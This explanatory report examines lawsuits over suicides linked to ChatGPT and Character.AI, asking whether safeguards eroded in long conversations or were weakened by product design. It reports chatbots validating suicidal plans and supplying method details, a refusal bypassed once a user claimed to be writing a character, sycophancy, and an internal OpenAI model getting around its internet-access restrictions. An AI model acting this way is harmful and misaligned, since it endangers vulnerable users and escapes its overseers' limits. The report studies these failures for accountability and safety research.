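- **Number of sessions.** No published total exists. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reporter that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times "over three sessions alone". That describes three sessions in which he counted the words, and there may have been many more. In the lawyers' statement he spoke of "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months", while one of the lawyers spoke of months of philosophical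 conversations.
- **Length of sessions.** This is unknown. Thirty-two uses over three sessions is about 11 per session, which could fit into a short exchange or a very long one.

If "a few conversations" is accurate, Mathias used ChatGPT far less than Adam, whose use ran to hundreds of messages a day. The safeguards would then have failed with much less use, though any of Mathias's conversations could still have been long.

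Mathias had written on the back of one of his paintings, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." He had come to describe himself using the word his father counted in the chats. That fits the family's belief that the conversations changed his outlook, but he was also reading philosophy outside ChatGPT.

### Amaurie Lacey and Zane Shamblin

The family of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey brought one of the seven suits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and validate the user. Amaurie had started using ChatGPT for help. His family alleges that it caused "addiction and depression" and ultimately gave him detailed guidance on suicide methods, according to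 The Express Tribune. The word "ultimately" suggests that ChatGPT's replies got worse over time, but this can't be confirmed without dated replies.

Zane Shamblin was 23, so protections for minors would not have applied to him. He also used GPT-4o. His parents are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents them. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and then gave him detailed instructions up to the moment of his death. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a coordination order from February, lists his case with Amaurie's.

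Shamblin's last session is useful for comparison because so much happened in one conversation of more than four hours. Adam Raine's chats stretched over months, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the earlier conversation the model was processing at any given point. CNN reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT first gave Shamblin a hotline number only near the end of his last session. The timing of that referral reverses the order in OpenAI's example. The referral may have depended more on how explicit his messages had become than on how long he had been writing.

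### The limits of selected chat logs

The families' lawyers chose the published excerpts to support a claim against OpenAI. The excerpts can show that ChatGPT wrote a particular sentence, but not how often it wrote similar things.

The Raine complaint quotes ChatGPT selectively. For the March 21 exchange, the lawyers summarize the safe reply in a short bracketed note, which says that ChatGPT initially resisted and gave crisis resources, but they quote the unsafe reply at length. Many other quotations contain ellipses. At more than 300 chats a day, ten days in April would include over 3,000 chats, and the complaint quotes from roughly 20 replies in Adam's last week.

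The excerpts also lack turn numbers and rarely show where one chat ended and another began, so readers usually can't tell whether a message was sent in a fresh chat or after 200 turns. The excerpts don't show what the memory feature had added to the context either.

OpenAI objected that the Raines had published selective portions of the chats, and filed fuller transcripts with the court under seal. Sealing protects Adam's privacy but keeps outsiders from checking the company's figure of more than 100 referrals. With the full logs, a researcher could compare the replies to Adam's repeated statements of intent in March and April.

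The table includes the two Character.AI cases. Entries about what a chatbot wrote rest on the published excerpts and on the families' allegations.

| Case | Age | Product and model | Span of use | Early referrals recorded? | Later replies worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta | 13 | Character.AI; model version unknown | Under three months with Hero | None, her parents allege | No; the replies stayed much the same |
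| Sewell Setzer III | 14 | Character.AI; model version unknown | About ten and a half months | One, from a different character | Unclear; few replies to the same phrase are public |
| Adam Raine | 16 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | About seven months | Yes, by March 2025; date of the first unknown | Yes in the excerpts, but his messages also changed |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT; model unknown | About three years; philosophical chats in roughly the last three months | Unknown | Alleged; full sequence not public |
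| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged; no dated replies |
| Zane Shamblin (adult) | 23 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Total unknown; last session over four hours | Not early in the last session; earlier sessions unknown | Alleged; comparison with earlier sessions unknown |

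## The view that long conversations pose an unsolved technical problem

The fuller transcripts of Adam Raine's chats are under seal. The argument that the safeguards failed because nobody knew how to keep them working in long conversations is therefore based on OpenAI's statements about its models in general and on experiments with other models.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness in long conversations. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described detecting conversations with signs of suicide risk as "an ongoing area of research". In May 2026 OpenAI still described recognizing risk that builds over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals can be subtle, scattered or buried in ordinary talk. OpenAI is a defendant, and its defense is stronger if the problem was hard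 to solve than if the company neglected it, so evidence from other sources counts for more.

Some evidence supports this view. Salmani and Lewis tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and all three gave fewer safe replies as a user kept pressing. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged trouble keeping a model safe over a whole conversation. One company's carelessness would not explain why its competitors have similar trouble. But the trouble could come from bad practices the companies share as easily as from a hard technical problem, so it helps to look at what might go wrong inside a long conversation.

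### Dessert for Saturday

Suppose a man is planning a dinner party with a chatbot's help. At turn 5 he mentions that his neighbor Tom, who is coming on Saturday, can't eat nuts. They then discuss wine, seating and a playlist. At turn 45 he asks, "What's an easy dessert for Saturday?"

Baklava is a bad suggestion for him because of a sentence he wrote forty turns earlier, though it would be fine for most people. To answer well, the model must have that sentence in its context and connect "Saturday" with Tom. That connection must also outweigh the turns in between, which all point to a cheerful, ordinary suggestion.

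Too much caution is also a mistake. If the man asks at turn 50 what to have for his own lunch, a warning about nuts is a nuisance, and after a few he may stop reading them.

Similarly, a request for help with a goodbye letter is ordinary if the user is changing jobs but alarming if they wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die.

### Safety training on short exchanges

According to Salmani and Lewis, most safety training rewards a model for its replies to short, single-prompt examples. The model must then apply what it learned to conversations hundreds of messages long, which may look nothing like its training examples. It often does so successfully, but this is not guaranteed.

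Training on long conversations is harder partly because there are so many possible ones. Salmani and Lewis built complete trees of short conversations, with two alternative messages at each of 11 steps, so each tree had 2,048 paths. A tree with 101 steps would have had about 2.5 × 10³⁰ paths, so they had to sample for conversations of that length.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, blamed the same mismatch between training and use for the drift they observed. The evidence for it is suggestive:

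- *IHBench* (2026) tested voice assistants, and 24 of 26 model configurations did worse at their tasks the further a conversation had gone. The decline was about three times as steep in open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would fit a diet of short training examples, but the test could not separate training data from other differences, such as model size.
- *DIAL* (2026) presents a way of steering a model toward a chosen concept. Adding earlier turns to half of the training examples reduced drift over ten turns. One variant with the same extra training still lost the concept at turn 2 if its cue appeared only at turn 1.
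- OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long stretches of independent work, and that training them for this kept them in line for longer.

OpenAI's result is the most relevant, because the company changed the training and saw the behavior change. But it gave no figures, and the model was doing technical work rather than talking to a teenager in distress. Whether the idea applies to Adam Raine's case also depends on how long the conversations in GPT-4o's safety training were, which OpenAI does not state in its posts.

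### Standing instructions in a growing context

In a nearly ideal test for erosion, Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own standing instruction, such as "Always reply in French." At each round they swapped in a fixed test question and checked whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 pairs of instructions, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its instructions.

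They suspected a cause in attention, the step in which a model weighs each earlier piece of text before producing the next one. The weights add up to 1, so the instruction's share is

π = (sum of the weights on the instruction's tokens)

If the model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token instruction would get half of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 0.5% in a 100,000-token one. In measurements of a smaller LLaMA2 model, however, the instruction's share stayed nearly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between rounds. Li and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, for a simplified model, in which the other speaker's words cause most of the drop. They called attention decay a hypothesis about what causes the drift, because they had shown only that the two occur together.

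The drift is well established, and newer models still show it. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models followed simple rules, such as "Don't use any pronouns", over 50-turn conversations. With a single rule to follow, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. When rules were added one after another, it fell by 63%. The testers dropped the oldest text when a conversation exceeded a model's context, so in some cases the rule itself may have disappeared. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) also treats the decline over a dialogue as an established finding.

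It is less clear how much this has to do with suicide. ChatGPT's crisis referrals came mainly from safety training rather than from instructions at the top of the context, which newer text can crowd out. Fading instructions would weaken whatever the company had added in its system prompt, but they can't by themselves explain the loss of a trained behavior.

The Character.AI chats pose another difficulty, because a character's description is also a standing instruction. If its influence simply faded, the Daenerys chatbot should have become less like the character, yet after months of chats it was calling Sewell Setzer "my sweet king". Something else must have kept it in character, most likely its own earlier messages.

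### Replies that follow earlier replies

Before any safety training, a language model learns to continue text. In a long transcript, a speaker's earlier replies are among the best clues to their next one. If the chatbot suggested almond cookies for Saturday at turn 20 and nobody objected, the transcript now contains a precedent for ignoring Tom's allergy.

Salmani and Lewis propose that each partial concession a model made in their tests stayed in the context and may have made the next one more likely. This would explain why the replies kept getting worse even when the user's messages looked safer. But the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all grew together, and the researchers say they did not isolate a cause.

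Li and colleagues have more direct evidence that a model picks up habits from the transcript. In their experiment, each chatbot saw only its own instruction, but over the rounds the tested chatbot began to follow its partner's. If the partner was told to be joyful, the tested chatbot became more joyful too. However, it was imitating the other speaker, not its own replies.

A model that imitates its earlier replies should repeat the good ones too. The many referrals that OpenAI counts in Adam's chats should therefore have made further referrals more likely, and perhaps they did. But according to his family, some of those referrals came with the information he had asked for. A model that imitated those replies would keep giving both.

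### Persona drift in emotional conversations

A language model can write as almost any character, and developers train it to write as a helpful assistant. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a writer known as Nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that this assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and that the model fills in the missing details from its training. Persona drift is the gradual move away from the assistant character.

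Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers at Anthropic, found a way to measure it in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, which are the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, which gave a direction called the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position along this axis indicates how much the model is operating as the assistant.

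Other models then played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models being tested stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but all moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

In a separate test of whether this matters for safety, the team put Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B into various roles and then asked it a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it complied (the correlation was moderate, 0.39 to 0.52). First replies close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

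The case studies come closest to the families' accounts. One simulated user became attached to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and finally said they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama, which had been cautious at first, endorsed the idea. Qwen told another withdrawn user, "I will be with you forever". These exchanges resemble in tone ChatGPT telling Adam "You're not invisible to me", but GPT-4o was not among the models tested, and a similar tone doesn't show that the cause was the same.

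The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. In one conversation, a run of practical questions brought Qwen back toward the assistant end of the axis, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time. So a model may drift in an emotional conversation because the user's messages become more emotional. If so, it would write much the same reply if such a message came early. That isn't quite erosion, although the latest message does depend on the conversation that led to it.

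The finding fits some of the deaths better than others. Lu and colleagues studied philosophical conversations about AI itself, which prompt a model to speculate about its own nature, while Mathias Habib's philosophical chats, as his family describes them, were about Stoicism and the meaning of life. Setzer was writing to a character from the start, so the model had no assistant persona to drift away from.

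### Sycophancy and memory

People who rate chatbot replies tend to favor agreeable ones. A developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then trains the chatbot to score well with it, which tends to make the chatbot agreeable too. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that such a chatbot might affirm dangerous thinking. They point out that a skilled therapist validates a patient's pain but also gently challenges distorted beliefs.

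This would make a chatbot too agreeable at turn 1 as well as at turn 300, so sycophancy can cause erosion only if it grows with the conversation. There is some evidence that it can. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research by Jain and colleagues in which giving a model more of the earlier interaction could make it more likely to agree with the user. A long conversation gives the model more of the user's opinions to agree with. ChatGPT agreed with Adam in April, telling him that his plan made "complete sense", but the published excerpts can't show whether it would have been less agreeable in September.

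Starting a new chat should undo much of this, since the old replies and accumulated opinions are gone, but a memory feature brings some of them back. If it records that a user considers the chatbot the only one who understands them, the next conversation starts with that note. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can sustain delusions across conversations and deepen a user's dependence. They describe a risk and do not report an experiment, so the idea that memory contributed to the deaths is conjecture.

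Switching memory off also has a drawback. The man planning the dinner would have to mention Tom again in every new chat. OpenAI makes a similar point about suicide, that a later conversation may seem harmless if the model has no access to the earlier one. In 2026 it introduced short safety notes to carry such warnings from one conversation to the next.

### Meaning scattered over many messages

The problem described so far is that a model responds worse than it could. A model might also respond sensibly to each message but miss what the messages mean together.

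Looking for faint signals in many conversations produces many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150 out of every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A hypothetical detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 143 people correctly and 999 by mistake, so about seven of every eight alarms would be false. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false positives.

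Experts don't have a perfect method for developers to copy either. When clinicians judged whether replies in OpenAI's tests were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who said that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide in the next couple of years.

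These difficulties are real, but they apply less to a chatbot than they might seem to. A false alarm that makes the next reply a little more careful does much less harm than one that sends the police to someone's door. A model also does not have to predict a death to withhold instructions from someone who has talked about dying.

Setzer's "coming home" is probably the best example in the published chats of meaning scattered across messages. But Juliana Peralta and Adam both said plainly that they were suicidal, so the difficulty of reading hints doesn't explain an inadequate answer to either of them.

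### How the full chats could separate the explanations

None of these experiments used the deployed products with real teenagers, so every link from a mechanism to a death is conjecture. Researchers could get better evidence if they had the sealed transcripts and access to the original model. They could then replay the Raine chats as Lu and colleagues replayed other conversations, keeping the user messages the same while changing one thing inside the model. This would show which change, if any, turned a dangerous reply into a safe one.

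| Proposed mechanism | Evidence in other settings | What to change in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training on short exchanges | Training on longer material reduced drift in some tests | Use a copy of the model with added training on long conversations |
| Fading instructions | Strong for rules about style and format | Repeat the system prompt just before the request |
| Imitation of earlier replies | Models copy the other speaker; the effect of their own replies is not isolated | Replace the model's earlier replies with safe ones |
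| Persona drift | Shown in three open-weight models with simulated users | Hold the activations near the assistant end |
| Sycophancy that grows with context | Some evidence on agreement in general | Remove the user's earlier opinions but keep the facts |
| Memory | A plausible warning, without an experiment | Switch memory off |
| Scattered meaning | OpenAI's internal tests on simulated high-risk chats | Place the earlier warning sign beside the request |

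More than one change might work, because the mechanisms can reinforce one another. For instance, a sycophantic reply becomes a precedent, which encourages the user to write a more emotional message.

### Was there a fix in 2024 and 2025?

By February 2024 researchers had published remedies for models' tendency to follow their instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. Li and colleagues compared three. The simplest repeats the system prompt, hidden from the user, before the user's messages. The second runs the model with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. The third, their own, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

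All three helped, but the stronger the correction, the worse the model did on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the prompt also takes space in the context. The experiments measured whether a model kept to rules such as answering in French, so they provide little evidence of how it would treat a suicidal user.

*Drift No More?* (2025) is more encouraging. In one four-turn example, a small model began to break a word limit, and a reminder of the original rules corrected it at once. Reminders take little effort, and any chatbot company could have used them, but their effect may not last. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then often fell faster than before.

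For persona drift, Lu and colleagues proposed "activation capping". At selected layers of the model they applied

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the model's activation, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a minimum. If the activation lies far enough toward the assistant end, nothing happens. If it falls short, the formula moves it up to the minimum. This cut harmful replies to one family of role-play tricks by nearly 60% without hurting the models' other abilities. In the replayed Llama conversation, the capped model recognized the user's suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress. But the work appeared in January 2026, after Peralta, Setzer and Raine had died, and its authors say that putting the method into real products remains an open challenge.

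Researchers were still working on the simpler problem that autumn. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) illustrates its method with an instruction to begin every reply with the letter *r*. Both the ordinary and improved systems had broken the rule by turn 4, but the improved one was following it again at turn 10.

On this evidence, no published method seems to have made a model dependable in long conversations in 2024 or 2025, but something could still have been done. Two months after its admission, OpenAI reported reliability of over 95% in long conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI designed the test and did not define "reliability" in the post, and even a 5% failure rate is serious when the subject is self-harm. Still, a problem that could be reduced so much in two months was probably tractable a year earlier. OpenAI's posts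 don't show whether it had lacked the better model that made the improvement possible or had not tried hard enough.

### Whether an unsolved weakness is a reason to limit the product

Even if the technical view is right and OpenAI did not know how to stop its safeguards from weakening in long conversations, a critic can reply that a company that knew about the weakness should have kept conversations short, at least for children. The phrase "learned over time" suggests that OpenAI knew about it before August 2025, but doesn't show how long the company had known.

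A limit on conversation length has drawbacks. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in a crisis amounts to abandoning them and may itself do harm. The user can also open a new chat, and without some record of the old one, the model starts again with no information about the crisis. A forty-turn limit would have protected the dinner host from persona drift, but his next chat would have started with no information about Tom. The right limit is also unclear. Li and colleagues saw drift within eight rounds, but a chatbot that stopped after eight would be useless for a lot of homework.

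These objections count against a crude cut-off for everyone, but not against a narrower restriction, such as refusing to act as a teenager's confidant once the teenager has talked about suicide, or adding protections from outside the model. A company can also delay a feature, or withhold it from minors, while it looks for a solution.

OpenAI has since shown that it can do something like this. In 2026 it gave some staff access to a model that could work independently for long periods, and the model did things the company's tests had not predicted, such as getting around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions. It then restored limited use without waiting for a complete solution, and by its own account the new monitoring still missed some minor incidents.

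Pausing an internal trial is much easier than restricting a product with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom are in no danger. But the public product exposed far more people to the weakness, including children whose parents didn't know what they were discussing with it. The technical difficulty may explain why GPT-4o answered Adam as it did, but not why OpenAI let a 16-year-old spend hours a day with a model whose safeguards it could not rely on in long conversations.

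## The view that the product was badly designed

The families' lawyers blame OpenAI's choices and reject the idea that the safeguards failed mainly because of a problem nobody could solve. Edelson PC, the Raines' law firm, calls OpenAI's account of safeguards that weaken in long conversations a "distraction" from those choices. Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center and Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law make a similar case for other families. In their brief, which accompanies the coordination order of the Superior Court of California (2026), they treat ChatGPT as a product with design defects, meaning flaws that make it unreasonably dangerous.

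Their argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI could see that a user was in danger.
2. It had ways to step in.
3. It already used them against other risks.
4. It chose not to use them for suicide, because it wanted people to keep talking.

If all four claims are true, it matters much less whether safety training wears off by turn 300, because the company could have protected Adam Raine in other ways. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused his death.

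### What OpenAI could see

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's crisis "in real-time" from September 2024 until his death. They give these figures:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- The moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%.
- The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.
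- Two-thirds of his conversations touched on mental health, and sessions often ran past 2 a.m.
- ChatGPT's memory recorded his age and that he had called it his "primary lifeline".

Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 1,275 mentions of suicide include good replies as well as terrible ones, because a reply that names a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The rise in flags may largely reflect heavier use. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, so the flagged share could have stayed near 1%. But a reviewer looking at his account would have seen 23 messages the classifier rated as almost certainly about self-harm.

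It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI had these figures while Adam was alive. They already appear in Hendrix's summary of the original suit, which the family filed before it could demand internal records. ChatGPT doesn't show users their scores, so the lawyers may have run Adam's chats through the Moderation API, the version of the classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers, which they also cite for the final photograph. In that case, the figures show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what the company recorded at the time. The complaint also says that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests that nobody had done one.

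In a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found that OpenAI was not yet looking for such signs. Their finding weakens the claim that OpenAI watched Adam decline, but supports the charge that it could have looked and didn't.

The photograph he sent on his last night suggests a different fault. According to the complaint, the classifier gave it a self-harm score of zero, although the model could assess what it showed. The lawyers cite an accuracy of up to 99.8% for the classifier, but a classifier that accurate can still miss many cases when the danger is rare. If 0.15% of users are at risk, as OpenAI later estimated, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.85% accurate.

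### The comparison with copyright

The Raines allege that OpenAI chose to use its blocking technology for copyright but not for self-harm, Bloomberg Government reported. ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of copyrighted books, and the Raines quote its refusals to reproduce Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and to draw a public figure for Adam.

The lawyers write that ChatGPT will refuse such requests "and stop the conversation", but their examples do not quite support this. The quoted replies only decline a request, and the one about the picture ends by offering other help. ChatGPT also refused Adam on March 21, until he said he was building a character.

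Copyright refusals may be harder to get past with an excuse, but the complaint doesn't report a test of this. A tester could ask for song lyrics and for dangerous instructions, give the same excuse for both, and repeat this at different points in long conversations. Even if the copyright refusals were harder to get past, that wouldn't necessarily show that OpenAI cared more about publishers than users, because software can compare a reply with a known song, while dangerous advice can take many forms.

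OpenAI's written rules offer the Raines some support. The February 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, allows no "good cause" exception for restricted content, a category that includes copyrighted text (OpenAI, 2025). The self-harm rule has no sentence ruling out such exceptions, although one would have applied directly to a boy who said he was asking for a story.

OpenAI's handling of threats to others is a better comparison. The company's human reviewers already read those conversations, so it had the staff and the means to have a person read an alarming message, but it described no such review for suicide. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, but privacy is a weaker reason for not letting its own reviewers read them.

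A suit over the death of Joshua Enneking in August 2025 shows how this gap could affect a user. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc.*, ChatGPT had told him that a detailed, imminent suicide plan would be escalated for police intervention. On the day he died, he allegedly spent hours giving it those details. His mother's lawyers say that nobody came and that OpenAI had no human review system to carry out the escalation ChatGPT had described.

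### A launch the day before Google's

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google was due to present its new Gemini model. The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned a later release and that Altman moved it forward to compete. They say in their suit that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025).

The Washington Post had investigated the launch in 2024, in a report that the Sun Journal republished. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* and Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* summarized its findings. They support some of the Raines' allegations but not others:

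| Allegation | Evidence beyond the complaint |
|---|---|
| OpenAI squeezed its safety tests into one week | The Post reported this, and a member of the testing team told it the timing was "squeezed" |
| It planned the launch party before it knew the model was safe | An anonymous source told the Post so |
| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time | The Post's sources described pressure to meet a date set by leadership, but Altman's personal role remains an allegation |
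| The rush drove out senior safety researchers | Jan Leike publicly said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products"; this does not show that the GPT-4o launch was the reason |
| More time would have exposed the danger to suicidal users | The squeezed tests concerned catastrophic risks, a different subject |

An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, according to Windows Central.

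The rushed tests are therefore good evidence about OpenAI's priorities but weak evidence about what led to Adam's death. Another month of testing whether GPT-4o could contribute to a catastrophe might not have included any conversations with a depressed teenager.

The complaint's other, more relevant criticism of the testing is that OpenAI judged GPT-4o's safety almost entirely by single prompts, even though it had built the product for long conversations. The Raines infer this from OpenAI's August 2025 report on its new model, GPT-5, which included scores for GPT-4o. On requests for self-harm instructions, they say, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent a single prompt and 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

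The scores don't establish all of that. OpenAI published them 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, so they don't show what it knew in May 2024. The longer test may also have used harder requests, which would explain part of the drop. But OpenAI could have run a multi-turn test on suicide before the launch, since researchers were already publishing tests of longer dialogues in February 2024.

In October 2025, 17 months after GPT-4o's release, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests, alongside its "longstanding" tests for suicide and self-harm. Until then, it had been testing how the model answered dangerous requests, but had not routinely tested whether lonely people came to depend on it.

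### The rewritten rules on suicide

The Raines allege that ChatGPT once had a rule to refuse to discuss suicide, and that OpenAI removed it in two steps to keep users talking.

The first document they rely on is a set of guidelines for the people who rated replies during training. OpenAI released it with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), and Fortune (2023) dated it to July 2022, with an update that December. It called for a refusal "such as 'I can't answer that'" when a user requested content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm.

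This guideline restricts content that promotes suicide, not all discussion of it. A girl who writes that she wants to die is not asking for such content. OpenAI said it was sharing only "a portion of our guidelines", on political and controversial topics, so its instructions on users in distress may have been in a part it did not share.

In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published its *Model Spec* (2024). It directed the model to give people a space to feel heard and provide crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines are right that this told ChatGPT to stay in the conversation. But the same document barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and showed a refusal as the correct answer to a question about suicide methods. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treated that ban as important enough to deserve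 its own rule.

The second change came in February 2025, when OpenAI moved the ban from a section on dangerous information, which also covered chemical and biological weapons, to one headed "Take extra care in risky situations". The Raines argue that this turned a prohibition into a request for caution. The new heading does sound milder, but the ban remained, with the same authority as the copyright rule, and the sample refusal was now longer and named the 988 hotline.

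The Raines also argue that the model's rules contradicted each other, because it had to refuse suicide requests but also assume good intentions and not ask users what they intended. They blame this on the rushed launch. However, the 2024 edition encouraged clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. The ban on asking about intent appears in the 2025 edition, in a passage on illegal behavior. That passage tells the model to comply only if no other rule forbids it, and helping with self-harm was already forbidden.

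It is also unclear how much either edition affected the chatbot Adam used. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, although parts came from earlier training documents. It said only that it intended to use the new text. In the 2025 edition, the company warned that its products did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. According to the family, ChatGPT was discussing methods with Adam in January, before the second change.

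Many of ChatGPT's replies to him broke OpenAI's published rules. The February edition required the model to avoid normalizing harmful behavior and to always advise immediate help when someone was in imminent danger. On April 11, ChatGPT assessed his preparations instead. This is better evidence that OpenAI failed to make the model follow its rules than that it wrote rules allowing such replies.

Part of the Raines' criticism still holds. They describe a pattern in which ChatGPT acknowledges a feeling, offers reassurance and then keeps the conversation going. Its reply on April 10, when it told Adam he did not owe his parents survival and offered to help with a letter, fits all three parts. A model that learned warmth more thoroughly than the ban would write something like this. Returning to flat refusals might not be the answer, since a refusal can leave someone in crisis alone, but OpenAI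 needed to check which instruction the model followed when the two conflicted.

### Memory, warmth and the wish to keep people talking

OpenAI turned memory on by default, and Adam's parents say he left it on. The company said memory would make ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat". The Raines say it let ChatGPT build a psychiatric profile of their son and use that profile to hold his attention. They also object to phrases such as "I'm here for you", which they say blur the line between generated text and real care, especially for a teenager.

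These features can be shown to have existed without internal documents, but their purpose and effect are disputed. Memory could make ChatGPT better at helping with homework and also make a lonely boy feel that it knew him. The Raines say that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, which is consistent with dependence but doesn't show which feature caused it.

The New York Times found evidence about OpenAI's motives by interviewing more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had worried that a model from spring 2025 was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. The company overruled the team after A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, showed that people kept coming back. The Decoder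 reported that the investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, including Adam.

This is the best support for the fourth step of the lawyers' argument, because employees raised a concern and the company put a measure of repeat use ahead of it. Counting returning users doesn't distinguish those who are dependent on the product from those who simply find it useful, so a 16-year-old who spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT would have counted as a success.

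The dates weaken the link to Adam, however. The description matches an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Adam had died two weeks earlier. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as if it covered his chats, but the admission concerned that update. Earlier versions may have had a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders were already receiving odd emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

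Fortune (2025) reported a related criticism from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. She said that in long chats with Allan Brooks, an adult who is also suing the company, the model had been in overdrive to agree with him.

The Raines also allege a financial motive, saying that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. Altman denied that the company chases usage for its own sake in an October 2025 post, which the complaint reproduces. He promised a more human-like ChatGPT for people who wanted one, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". He was referring to a future version, and the Times report describes a case in which OpenAI did base its decision on usage.

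### Character.AI and children

The design argument is simpler against Character.AI because it depends less on what happened inside the company. When Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer used the app, it had no crisis banner, and Apple's store listed it as suitable for 12-year-olds.

The company, not its users, decided whether a 13-year-old could open the app and whether a hotline appeared when she wrote that she was suicidal. The criticism of the design therefore applies even if users create almost all the characters, as the company says.

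The company added a banner around the time Garcia sued, and it is hard to believe that it needed new research to do so. Setzer's talk of "coming home" might not have triggered the banner, but Peralta said plainly and repeatedly that she was suicidal.

If former Google employees are right about the weakness of Meena, the founders' earlier chatbot, the founders also had reason to expect trouble. That makes their decision to offer a similar product to children harder to defend, though it doesn't prove they knew how to fix the weakness.

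### Warnings before the deaths

Critics also point to what the companies could have learned from others. The main warnings, in order, were:

- Before Character.AI's launch in 2022: Google employees saw Meena's difficulty with indirect talk of suicide.
- March 2023: the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on the companion app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot.
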